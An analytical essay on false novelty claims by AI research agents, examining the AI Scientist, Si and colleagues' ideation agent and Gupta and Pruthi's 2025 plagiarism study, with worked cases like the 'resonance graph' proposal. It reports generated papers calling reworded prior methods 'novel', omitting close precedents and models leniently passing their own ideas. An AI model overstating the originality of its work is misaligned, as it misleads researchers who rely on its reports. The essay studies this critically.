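# False novelty claims by AI research agents and the prior work they missed

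## What a claim of novelty asserts and what a search can show

In 2024 an AI system built by Chenglei Si and colleagues wrote a research proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) matches the proposal part by part to a method published in 2023 by other researchers, who called the same object a "weighted adjacency matrix".

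The proposal came from an AI research agent, which is a system built on a language model that proposes research ideas and sometimes also runs the experiments or proofs and writes them up. Since 2024, such agents have presented ideas, proofs and findings as new. Some of these turned out to match existing work, but others have held up. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe AI solutions to three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, as a watershed for AI in mathematical research. AI can therefore produce new results, but how well supported a particular claim of novelty is depends first on what kind of claim it is.

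### The logic of the claim

A novelty claim is an absence claim, because it asserts that no earlier work contains a given idea, method, proof or finding. It is false if any paper, book, thesis or lecture note that existed before a certain date contains the idea.

One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but no quotation can establish one, because a quotation shows only what one document contains. Even a sentence such as "this question is still open" only reports the result of somebody's search. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, and marks each as open or solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the site, according to which "open" means roughly that at least one professional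 mathematician looked on the internet for a published solution and did not find one. That is useful to know, but it is much weaker than showing that nobody has solved the problem.

A correct proof does not show that a result is new. Proof assistants such as Lean check that a theorem follows from its premises, not whether someone has already proved it. Feng and colleagues, who ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 Erdős problems, found that the hardest step for their experts was working out whether a solution already existed. At one point they counted nine of the agent's solutions as new. They later reduced the count to five because they had found earlier work in the literature, not mistakes in the mathematics. They call even the final classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

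An idea can also lack a precedent because it is wrong. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research agents, warns that output which appears original may rest on unverifiable claims or invented connections between sources. A search for earlier versions of a nonsensical idea will usually find nothing, so the lack of results is not evidence that the idea is good.

A research proposal normally contains several contributions that a novelty claim could be about: a problem, a method, and perhaps a dataset or a result. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, argue that novelty belongs to these single contributions and not to the proposal as a whole, since most papers, including very original ones, are not new in every part. For example, if a proposal applies a well-known method to a problem nobody has posed before, "this proposal is new"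 is true only of the problem.

### Forms of prior work

Prior work is earlier work that contains substantially the same idea, even if it uses different words. It takes several forms, some harder to find than others.

The resonance graph is an example of an existing method described in new terms. A single earlier paper contains the whole idea, and a specialist who has read that paper can recognise it. But a search using the new terms may never find the paper.

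Other ideas mix two or three papers. On the scale that Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts, a direct copy maps one-to-one onto one or two earlier works, while "combined borrowing" means that a significant portion of the method comes from two or three. A reader who compares such a proposal with one paper at a time will find each only partly similar. The novelty claim is also less clearly false here, because the combination itself may be new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often rearrange known ideas, and that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked. They think experts can need a lot of time to tell a significant new idea from repackaging, and I see no reason to expect a clear boundary between the two.

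Prior work is harder to find when it covers a result only as a special case of a general theorem. A theorem about all convex shapes settles a question about ellipses even if the word "ellipse" never appears in the paper, and a searcher has to do some mathematics to notice this. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that earlier general theorems covered some of the solutions for which they could find no precedent.

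The answer to Erdős problem 1089 was in a passing comment in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved anything. According to Scientific American, such solutions stay hidden because solving one of the more obscure Erdős problems is rarely worth a journal submission, and later papers rarely cite the solution. Following citations, the usual way to trace an idea backwards, therefore usually misses them.

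Some prior work was never published. Feng and colleagues suspect that people found several of the agent's solutions years ago but did not think them important enough to publish. Even a thorough literature search cannot find such work. Its existence would disprove a claim to be the first person or machine ever to have had the idea, but not a claim limited to the published record.

### False claims and unwarranted claims

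A novelty claim is false if prior work exists, and unwarranted if the search behind it was too weak to support it. Either fault can occur without the other. A system that announces a new method without searching the literature may still be right that the method is new. A mathematician who searched for weeks before announcing a solution to problem 1089 could still have missed the remark from 1981, and so made a false claim on reasonable grounds.

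Showing that a novelty claim is false requires producing the earlier work, but a critic can show that it is unwarranted just by examining the search: which databases, which queries, how many results, and who or what compared them with the idea. This difference matters for AI research agents because they generate ideas far faster than experts can trace them to earlier work, while the search procedure is often public.

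### How an agent checks its own ideas

In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe the typical research agent as a language model that breaks a question into smaller queries, calls search engines and other tools, keeps notes on what it finds, and writes up an answer. The most ambitious agents, which they call full-stack AI scientists, also propose hypotheses and run code to test them. Usually, the user supplies a topic, the agent collects papers on it and drafts a batch of ideas, and a filter removes some of them. The remaining ideas are tested in experiments or passed to a human reader.

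That filter usually includes a novelty check, in which the system searches for prior work and decides whether to keep an idea. In the retrieval step, the model writes search queries and sends them to an academic search engine, which returns candidate papers, often only as titles and abstracts. In the judgement step, a model compares the idea with those candidates and decides whether any is substantially the same.

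The judge can only recognise a source that the search has found, so the chance of catching a copy is the chance that the search finds the source multiplied by the chance that the judge then recognises it. Suppose the search finds the source for 60% of copies, and the judge recognises 90% of those. The check then catches 54% of copies, and a perfect judge would raise that only to 60%. Gupta and Pruthi tested the two parts separately and concluded that retrieval was the bottleneck.

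Designers also have to decide what the system does when a search is inconclusive. In their survey of agents, Liu and colleagues describe CoI-Agent, which accepts an idea as novel if the search returns no papers. This rule treats a failed query as proof of novelty, which is the weakest possible basis for claiming that no prior work exists. Another agent, the AI Scientist, rejects an idea if the model has not reached a decision after ten rounds of searching.

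### What "nothing found" is worth

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of ideas with prior work that the check rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of new ideas that it wrongly rejects. Neither means much alone, since a check that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Comparing each idea with more papers can raise both rates. For example, a judge that wrongly reports a match in 1% of comparisons will reject nearly 10% of new ideas if it compares each one with ten papers and its errors are independent.

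Researchers can measure the catch rate by disguising published papers as proposals and counting how many the check rejects. To measure the false alarm rate, they need ideas known to be new, which is hard to establish for the same reason as the original novelty claim, because it means showing that no earlier work exists. Liu and colleagues approximate such a set with ideas that other researchers published after a cutoff date.

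Let p be the share of ideas that have prior work before any check, r the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. The chance that an idea which passed the check still has prior work is

p(1−r) / [p(1−r) + (1−p)(1−f)]

The numerator is the share of all ideas that have prior work but still pass. The denominator is the share of all ideas that pass, whether or not they have prior work.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 ideas, of which 200 have prior work (p = 0.20), and the check never rejects a new idea (f = 0). With a catch rate of 0.50, the check stops 100 of the 200, so 100 of the 900 surviving ideas, or 11%, have prior work. With a catch rate of 0.05, it stops only ten, so 190 of the 990 surviving ideas, or 19%, have prior work. That is less than one percentage point below the 20% expected without any check. In both cases, the system reports that it found no earlier version of the surviving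 ideas.

Under the same assumptions, a check would need a catch rate of about 0.96 to bring the figure down to 1%. The figure also depends on the share of ideas that had prior work before the check. If half did, a third of the ideas that passed a check with a catch rate of 0.50 would still have prior work.

False alarms also make things worse. Whenever r and f are equal, the formula gives p. A check that rejected half of all ideas by coin toss would look strict, but the share of ideas with prior work would be the same among those that pass, so a high rejection rate is not evidence of a good check.

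The formula can mislead because a catch rate is an average over the kinds of prior work in the test. A check might catch nearly every reworded abstract but almost no offhand remarks, so the prior work it misses would be mostly offhand remarks. A catch rate measured on disguised machine-learning papers is weak evidence of how well the check would find prior work on an obscure mathematics problem.

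### A claim that fits its search

The write-up of Erdős problem 728 contains a properly limited claim of novelty. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, to obtain a Lean proof that, roughly speaking, this gap can be as large as any chosen constant times log n for infinitely many n, with a and b both well below n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, turned the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics and described the search for earlier solutions. He writes that it is "impossible to disprove the possibility" that one exists, but that the people involved had found none "as of the date of this writing".

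Sothanaphan also names the searcher as KoishiChan, a participant in the website's forum who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved. That record is informal evidence that KoishiChan finds a high share of the earlier solutions to such problems, though nobody knows how many KoishiChan had missed. The mathematician Terence Tao announced the result with a similar reservation, writing that to the best of the group's knowledge it was not in the literature, although they had found similar results with similar proofs.

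The closest of these was a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance. It counts the carries when adding n to itself to show that, for each fixed k, n + k divides the central binomial coefficient (2n choose n) for almost all n. The AI proof also counts carries, but it lets k grow with log n and handles a more complicated divisor. After seeing it, Pomerance extended his argument in a note and reached very similar results. The 2015 paper does not contain the theorem, and the note came too late to be prior work, but a claim that the method was new would have been much harder to defend.

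## How the systems of 2024 certified their own ideas as new

Two papers from 2024 describe early novelty checks in enough detail to follow each step. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of the same name that turns a small piece of starting code into a finished machine-learning paper. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes an agent that writes only research proposals, which experts rated against human ones.

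Both systems ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what an agent can invent today. But their design is still common. According to Liu and colleagues, most AI scientist systems use some kind of novelty check, for example one that searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

### The AI Scientist's idea loop

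A run of the AI Scientist starts from a working program, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and one or two simple research ideas written by people. The prompt describes the model as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish, and includes the code and all the ideas so far. The model then writes the next idea, with a title, an experimental plan and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It has three rounds to revise the idea, and the process repeats until there are about 50 ideas.

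The novelty score at this stage is a guess, because the literature search comes later. In one run on grokking, the first six ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated all received novelty scores between 7 and 9. Grokking is when a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Lu and colleagues warn that language models tend to overrate their own ideas in this way.

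The search has its own prompt, which tells the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and gives it access to Semantic Scholar. In each round the model either announces a decision or writes a query, which returns the top ten results with their abstracts. The search is limited to ten rounds, so the model can see at most about 100 abstracts.

Under the prompt, the model should call an idea novel if, "after sufficient searching", it has found no paper that significantly overlaps. The prompt does not define "sufficient" or set a minimum number of queries, so as written it would allow a verdict in the first round, before any results have come back. The system rejects ideas that are still undecided after ten rounds, but this does not prevent a wrong verdict in an early round.

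The prompt also includes the advice that a query works best if the model can recall the paper's exact title or authors. This is sensible for looking up a known paper, but a novelty check has to find papers unfamiliar to the searcher.

The model that came up with an idea also wrote the search queries, read the results and decided whether the idea was new. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to compare the novelty of different models' ideas. By their counts, totalled across three research areas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 146 of 154 ideas as new (95%), GPT-4o 136 (88%), DeepSeek Coder 125 (81%) and Llama 3.1 405B 108 (70%). GPT-4o passed all 51 ideas in its grokking run. Llama, which had the lowest pass rate, also wrote the worst papers. The counts don't show whether a high pass rate came from original ideas or lenient judging.

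The search sometimes changed the outcome from the model's first guess. In the grokking run, Claude gave a proposal about "lottery tickets" (small subnetworks that can be trained on their own) 8 out of 10 for novelty, then marked it as not novel after the search. It gave a human-written starting idea about batch size only 4, but that idea passed.

Lu and colleagues tested another part of the system, an automated reviewer that scores finished papers, on 500 conference submissions whose acceptance decisions they knew. For the novelty check, they report only how many ideas passed, not what share of the unoriginal ideas it caught.

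### How the finished papers described their novelty

Lu and colleagues examine at length one generated paper, *DualScale Diffusion*, about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The paper splits the denoising network into two branches, one meant for overall structure and one for local detail, and the network learns how much to weight each branch at each step. Claude had rated the idea 8 for novelty, and it passed the search.

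The finished paper, whose bibliography has nine entries, turned the verdict that the idea was new into a claim about the literature. The abstract proposes "a novel architecture", the list of contributions repeats the word "novel", and the related work section says the method "addresses a unique niche in the literature".

Lu and colleagues were more careful, writing that, to the best of their knowledge, the direction had not been widely studied. They also thought the network resembled a mixture of experts, a common design in which several subnetworks share the work and a learned gate weights their outputs. The system called its architecture novel, but the related work section of its paper does not mention mixtures of experts. This omission does not prove that the paper copied anything.

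The automated reviewer repeated the claim that the method was new, listing the "novel approach" first among the paper's strengths. It scored the paper higher for originality than for quality, clarity or significance, although it recommended rejection. It worked from the text of the manuscript, which described the method as novel.

After the experiments are finished, the system searches the literature again while writing the paper, for up to 20 rounds, to find papers to cite. This step sometimes failed, leaving two of the ten papers that Lu and colleagues selected for display without a related work section. They list trouble finding the most relevant papers among the system's common failures, and report that it often produced very similar ideas in different runs and even with different models. They advise readers to treat the generated papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their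 scientific content at face value. In their abstract, however, they write without reservation that the system "generates novel research ideas".

### From 4,000 ideas to a shortlist

Si and colleagues built a simple agent to compare AI ideas with human ones. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered seven topics in prompting, the study of how to phrase instructions to language models. The topics included factual accuracy, computer code and uncertainty.

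For each topic, the agent first collected up to 120 papers from Semantic Scholar by searching for keywords, looking up particular papers and following their references. The model scored the papers for relevance, for whether they reported experiments, and for how likely they were to inspire new projects. The papers were used to generate ideas. The check for prior work came later and used a separate search.

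The model then wrote 4,000 short "seed ideas" per topic. About half the time, its prompt included the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the 20 best. The prompt also listed the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

The agent still repeated ideas. To find duplicates, the researchers used a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, and counted two ideas as duplicates if the similarity was above 0.8. Removing duplicates left only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%. Some similar ideas still counted as different. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both ask a model to consider several possible answers at once, but their similarity was 0.77. This step compares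 the agent's ideas only with one another, so it cannot detect a copy of a published paper.

The model expanded the surviving ideas into full proposals, with a motivation, a method, an experimental plan and examples. To check novelty, the agent retrieved the ten papers most relevant to each proposal, and the model compared the proposal with each paper separately. If the model judged any paper equivalent to the proposal, the agent dropped the proposal. A second filter removed proposals that were impractical or inconsistent.

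A tournament then chose the best of the remaining proposals. Si and colleagues had found that the model was bad at predicting review scores directly, but that it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when given pairs of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They therefore had it compare the proposals in pairs over five rounds, with a point for each win. This favored proposals that resembled accepted papers, whether or not they were new.

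### What a rejection rate of 1% implies

The novelty and feasibility filters together removed about 1% of the proposals, or roughly two per topic. On its own, this figure is as ambiguous as the AI Scientist's pass rates.

The rejection rate does limit the catch rate, however, because the check cannot have caught more copies than the number of proposals it rejected. If p is again the share of proposals with prior work and r is the catch rate, p × r is at most 0.01, so r is at most 0.01/p. The check therefore caught at most 10% of the copies if a tenth of the proposals had prior work, and at most 4% if a quarter did. The true limit is lower, since some of the rejections were for feasibility.

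The same calculation is less damning for the AI Scientist. Claude rejected about 5% of its own ideas in that system, so if a quarter of them had prior work, the check could have caught at most 21% of that quarter. Nobody knew in 2024 what share of either system's ideas had prior work. Gupta and Pruthi later measured directly how weak such checks were, and found that some of the showcased outputs overlapped with earlier papers.

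### The blind-rating study

The best-known evidence that the agent's ideas were new came from a human study by Si and colleagues, who recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas. Twenty-four people did both, so there were 104 participants. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

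The study compared three sets of 49 proposals: the human ideas, the AI ideas ranked highest in the tournament, and AI ideas Si picked by hand from the agent's output. The two AI sets shared 17 ideas. Each human idea had an AI counterpart on the same topic, so a preference for certain topics could not explain a difference in scores.

Reviewers rated the ideas without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same format to hide differences in style, and Si checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

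Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 and briefly explained their scores, for a total of 298 reviews. On the novelty scale, 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, 6 that it was probably different enough, and 8 that it differed in major ways from all existing ideas. Reviewers were encouraged to search online and told to count everything that had appeared before July 2024 as existing work. They were supposed to name similar papers if they gave a low score, but only had to write a short justification for a high one.

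These are the average scores when each review counts separately:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored higher for novelty than the human ideas, with p < 0.01 in a two-tailed Welch's t-test. This test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two averages, without assuming that both groups' scores are equally spread out. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when a study makes several comparisons.

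"Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?" repeated its novelty test with one average score per idea, because reviews of the same idea are not independent. Human ideas averaged 4.86, AI ideas 5.62 (p = 0.03), and AI ideas picked by hand 5.78. In case some reviewers were more generous than others, the paper also compared the scores that each reviewer had given to the different sets. On average, a reviewer scored the AI ideas 0.94 points higher for novelty than the human ones.

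The novelty result therefore held in all three tests. The other differences were less stable. For example, the AI ideas' advantage in excitement was no longer significant when each idea counted once.

Si and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the AI had not beaten the experts' best work. The study also covered only prompting research, and nobody had yet carried out the ideas. Reviewers often disagreed. When the researchers split them into two groups and checked whether both ranked the same ideas near the top or bottom, agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance. The comparable figure for human reviewers at another machine-learning conference was 66%. When Si and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's automated reviewer against their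 human scores, agreement was even lower, at 43.3%.

### What a blind rating leaves unmeasured

A blind rating is a fair way to find out which of two sets of ideas seems newer to experts. But a reviewer who has never seen a similar paper, and does not find one in a quick search, will give a high novelty score even if such a paper exists. One reviewer praised an AI proposal as an idea "that I have not heard of before", but the idea could still have been published.

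In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not novel. But a review took 32 minutes on average, including reading, giving five scores and writing explanations, which left little time to find the same method in papers that describe it in different terms.

If reviewers overlooked prior work equally often in human and AI ideas, both averages would be too high, but the gap between them could still be right. The gap is too large only if the prior work behind the AI ideas was harder to spot.

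There is some reason to suspect this. Reviewers said that the human ideas tended to build on known techniques, and a proposal presented as a variation on a familiar method is easy to compare with that method. The AI proposals had names such as "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", which the rewriting step could not remove because its instructions forbade renaming any method. The study cannot show how much this difference mattered, since nobody traced the ideas in either group back to their sources.

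One example is the resonance graph proposal, which Gupta and Pruthi matched to a method from 2023. It was one of eight proposals, four human and four AI, that Si and colleagues drew at random and published with their reviews. Its average overall score was 6, defined on the review form as marginally above the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference. The human proposal paired with it scored 5.5.

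The AI ideas also averaged less than 6 for novelty, the score defined on the form as probably different enough for a new paper. The ratings supported the claim that the AI ideas were more novel than the experts' ideas, but not the stronger claim that the typical AI idea was new.

Reviewers also cannot tell from a proposal whether the idea works. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned human or AI ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper. When experts reviewed the results blind, the ranking reversed on many measures and the human ideas scored higher. The study tested whether the ideas led to good research, so it does not settle how many of them had prior work.

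### The AI Scientist in *Nature*

In March 2026 *Nature* published a new account of the AI Scientist. By then Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system with university researchers, included the claim of novelty when it described the system's history. It wrote that the first version "autonomously generated novel ideas".

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes two versions of the system. The older version, which starts from human-written code, still queries Semantic Scholar in up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. The newer version writes its own code from scratch and searches the literature while drafting a proposal, to look for gaps and avoid rediscovering known results. If it finds a close match, it can change the idea, whereas the older version could only reject it.

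The main new evidence came from a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, where the researchers submitted three AI-generated papers with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would very likely have got it accepted, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

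This shows that a generated paper could satisfy workshop reviewers, but it is weak evidence of novelty. People had selected the three papers from a larger output for their fit with the theme, correct code and correct formatting. The criteria did not include a separate search for prior work.

Lu and colleagues list naive ideas, faulty experiments and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, and say it is unclear whether such systems can make great conceptual leaps. They warn that automated paper-writing could "repurpose the ideas of others without giving proper credit". In the article's main text, they report a new test of the automated reviewer on papers from before and after its model's training cutoff, but no such test of the novelty check. Liu and colleagues tested seven existing novelty checks in October 2026.

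## The 2025 study in which experts looked for copying

In the blind ratings of 2024, experts judged how new the AI proposals seemed, but nobody had yet searched for papers that the proposals might repeat. Gupta and Pruthi organised such a search in a study they submitted for review in February 2025. They gave experts 50 documents written by AI research agents, told them to presume that each one reworded something already published, and asked them to find the original. For 12 of the documents (24%), an expert found earlier work containing all or much of the method, and the researchers who wrote that work agreed. The study appeared in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, where it won an Outstanding Paper award.

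### How the experts searched

The documents came from the two 2024 systems. Si and colleagues' agent wrote 40 proposals, including 36 new ones and four that its makers had already published as examples. The other ten documents were papers by the AI Scientist that Lu and colleagues had chosen to display.

The researchers generated the new proposals by running the agent's public code on 12 topics in natural language processing, such as machine translation, long documents and false statements by language models. To save money, they generated 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000, which left about 138 distinct ideas, compared with about 200 in the original study. They kept the agent's novelty check and gave it as many searches as before, so every proposal that reached an expert had already passed it.

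Twelve experts each received five proposals on a topic they knew and chose three to examine. One of the twelve and a thirteenth expert examined the 14 published examples. Gupta himself was one of the 13.

The written instructions left no doubt about what the researchers expected. They stated the hypothesis that AI proposals contain a good deal of plagiarism, and recommended a suspicious state of mind that ended with the words "Let me find the original paper to prove this point". Experts usually needed to read only the title, problem, motivation and method. To find candidates, they could use OpenScholar, a tool that searches scientific papers and summarises what it finds. They then scored each document for similarity:

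| Score | How the proposed method relates to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | It maps one-to-one onto methods in one or two closely related papers |
| 4 | A significant portion mixes parts of two or three earlier works |
| 3 | It is fairly similar to existing methods, but no small set of papers matches it exactly |
| 2 | It bears a very slight resemblance to existing papers and is mostly new |
| 1 | It is completely new |

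Only scores of 4 and 5 counted as plagiarism, and the instructions described anything lower as ambiguous. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, the researchers asked the earlier paper's authors for their assessment and adjusted the score to match.

The earlier paper had to date from April 2024 or before, which the instructions gave as the cut-off date for Claude, the model that wrote the proposals. Experts could mention later matches only as a comment. This rule makes sense for judging what the model could have absorbed in training, but it is too lenient as a test of novelty, because a paper from June 2024 disproves a novelty claim made that winter just as well as a paper from 2023 does.

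### Eighteen cases, then twelve

The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. After the researchers who wrote the earlier papers had given their views, 12 documents (24%) still had a score of 4 or 5. Five of the 12 were among the 14 published examples: three papers by the AI Scientist and two proposals by Si and colleagues' agent. The rest were seven of the 36 new proposals (19%).

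The paper reports both totals because they measure different things. The higher one is the share of documents in which a suspicious expert saw serious overlap, and the lower one is the share in which the people who knew the earlier work best agreed that the overlap was serious. Gupta and Pruthi put the lower figure in their abstract. Some accounts use the higher one, including ISG (2025), a research group at the University of Siegen, which wrote that up to a third of the tested papers had recycled earlier ideas.

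The 36% reflects what the experts believed and is a poor upper estimate of how much copying there was. The area chair who summed up the peer reviews described it as including "suspected instances", which makes the extra six documents sound like open cases. But Gupta and Pruthi told a reviewer that the earlier papers' authors had lowered the score by one point in 33.3% of cases (six of the 18) and by two or more in 22.2% (four). A cut of two points takes even a 5 down to 3, so these authors had rejected the expert's verdict in at least four of the six extra cases.

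The confirmation step could only lower the total, because the researchers did not send documents scored 3 or below to anyone. A copy that the expert had missed or underrated therefore appeared in neither figure.

Gupta and Pruthi report partial overlap with prior work, below the threshold, in another 32% of the documents. Experts judged only two of the 50 to be completely new. Few published papers would be judged completely new either, so the low number is weak evidence against the agents.

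The results also give a rough idea of how well the agent's novelty check worked. If the filters again removed about 1% of proposals, and 19% of the remaining ones were copies, the check caught at most about 5% of the copies.

### The resonance graph, step by step

The clearest case is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the four examples that Si and colleagues had published. It proposes a way to estimate how much to trust a language model's answer. The expert traced it to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun. Both methods sample several answers to the same question and use agreement among them as a sign of confidence.

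| Step | AI proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate five varied attempts at a solution, using different example prompts and randomness settings | Generate m responses to the same input |
| 2 | Ask the model how well each pair of attempts agrees | Calculate a similarity score for each pair of responses |
| 3 | Build a "resonance graph" from these judgements | Treat each response as a node and define a "weighted adjacency matrix" |
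| 4 | Compute a "resonance score" from each node's centrality, for example with PageRank | Use the average distance from the centre as the measure of uncertainty |
| 5 | Turn the score into a calibrated estimate with isotonic regression | Point out that the measures could easily be calibrated to the probability of a correct answer |

The third row contains the renaming that makes the proposal look original. A weighted adjacency matrix is a table with one row and one column for each response, and each cell holds the similarity between two responses. A graph with weighted links stores the same numbers in another form. Five responses form ten pairs, so either version requires ten comparisons. If four responses agree and the fifth contradicts them, the four will be close together and the fifth far from the centre in both versions.

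The two methods differ in some details. The proposal uses PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, which scores a node by its links to other well-connected nodes, while the 2023 method uses distance to the centre. The proposal also varies the prompts and names a specific calibration technique. A researcher could honestly have presented these changes as possible improvements to the 2023 method. The novelty claim would then have covered only a new way to score the graph, which is much less than a new approach to uncertainty.

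Lin's team reviewed the proposal and confirmed the score of 5. The scale requires a one-to-one mapping of methods, which exists at the level of the five steps.

### The AI Scientist's two-expert network

According to an appendix to the study, an expert traced one of the AI Scientist's papers, *DualDiff*, to *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, a paper on mixture-of-experts diffusion models that Byeongjun Park and colleagues released in March 2024, only weeks before the cut-off. *DualDiff* feeds data to two "expert" networks, and a gating network sets how much weight each one's output receives. Its design is similar to that of *DualScale Diffusion*, which is a separate paper.

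The appendix matches three components of DualDiff to components of Park's model. DualDiff's two experts correspond to the several experts in Park's model, and the study describes the gating mechanisms as identical. DualDiff's "diversity loss", a training penalty meant to help the model capture several modes, or clusters, in its data, corresponds to Park's "diffusion prior loss". The AI Scientist searched for papers to cite but did not cite Park's.

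This match is looser than the one with Lin's method. Park's penalty has a different purpose from DualDiff's: it encourages similar denoising tasks to share a path through the network and keeps conflicting tasks apart. Both penalties use distances between pairs, and the appendix calls them closely analogous, not identical. DualDiff also combines a lower and a higher resolution, which the appendix traces to a separate 2023 paper on training diffusion models at several resolutions. A method that maps onto two papers can score a 5, and Park's team confirmed the assessment, but a stricter judge might have given a 4.

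### Why the blind reviewers missed the source

Si and colleagues' reviewers had rated the resonance graph proposal without identifying Lin's paper. The study suggests they missed it "likely" because they were asked to rate novelty and feasibility, not to search for a source. An expert told to find the original has to keep looking even after the proposal seems unfamiliar, when a reviewer rating it could stop.

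Experts who were told to look for copying found sources for documents that had impressed other experts, but it is an inference that the instruction made the difference. The second group also consisted of different people, knew that an AI had written every document, and had a recommended search tool. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would have to give the same proposals to similar experts and randomly assign each expert either neutral instructions or instructions to look for copying.

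The experts also took more time. Gupta and Pruthi told their peer reviewers that experts often spent over an hour on a single document, while Si and colleagues' reviewers averaged 32 minutes. Nobody measured how many more sources an expert finds with an extra half hour.

The blind reviewers also had no particular earlier paper in mind. Anyone who puts Lin's paper next to the proposal can follow the correspondence in a few minutes, but it is hard to think of that paper among the many on uncertainty in language models. The study has direct evidence of this difficulty only for language models, which recognised copies far more often when the researchers gave them the source. People plausibly have the same trouble, but the study did not test them with and without the source.

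The new vocabulary may have made the source harder to recall. A specialist who knows Lin's method as a weighted adjacency matrix might not connect it with "resonance". The two texts do use different terms, but it is a guess that the change misled any reviewer. Researchers could test this by putting the standard terms back into such proposals and having new reviewers rate both versions.

### Whether suspicion inflated the count

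Two of the four peer reviewers objected that experts told to presume plagiarism will tend to find it. Gupta and Pruthi compared this to software testing, arguing that people who assume a program contains bugs find more of them, and that because anyone can then confirm each bug objectively, the assumption leads to a better estimate of how many there are.

The comparison works for finding a candidate paper but not for judging how closely it matches. Suspicion helps with the search and can do little harm there, since an expert can't find a paper that doesn't exist. But it can distort the judgement. A programmer confirms a bug by running the program, whereas whether two methods correspond "one-to-one" depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. Researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered ten of the 18 high scores, which suggests that the experts did overrate similarity.

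The confirmation step corrected some of this, but it relied on the original authors, who had their own stake in the answer. One peer reviewer worried that it depended on authors confirming somebody else's suspicion. Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, which reproduces the opening of a news feature in *Nature*, reports that in January 2025 two researchers from India told Park by e-mail that an AI-generated manuscript had used methods from one of his papers without credit. If the e-mail was worded that way, Park was responding to an accusation rather than comparing the two texts with no prior suggestion of copying. Authors may also be inclined to see their own ideas in other people's work. Still, the many lowered scores show that they did not simply agree. Gupta and Pruthi defend the choice by arguing that nobody else knows the original methods as well and that hiring independent specialists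 for every topic would have cost too much.

Letting experts choose three proposals out of five could also have raised the rate. According to the reply to reviewers, experts picked those closest to their expertise. But the instructions were to "find plagiarism in any and only 3 LLM proposals", which an expert could take as an invitation to pick the three that looked most familiar. If, in the worst case, none of the 24 unpicked proposals were copies, the rate among the new proposals would be 7 in 60, or 12%, instead of 7 in 36, or 19%.

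The published examples probably helped to suggest the hypothesis, so they are weaker evidence for it than proposals generated afterwards. Gupta had read ten of them during exploratory work and given six a score of 4 or 5, and these cases went into the total after the earlier papers' authors had adjusted the scores. Only five published examples remained in the final count, so at least one of Gupta's six fell below the threshold. The published examples do show that systems' makers had displayed work with close precedents, but the 19% among the new proposals is a better guide to what the agent normally produced.

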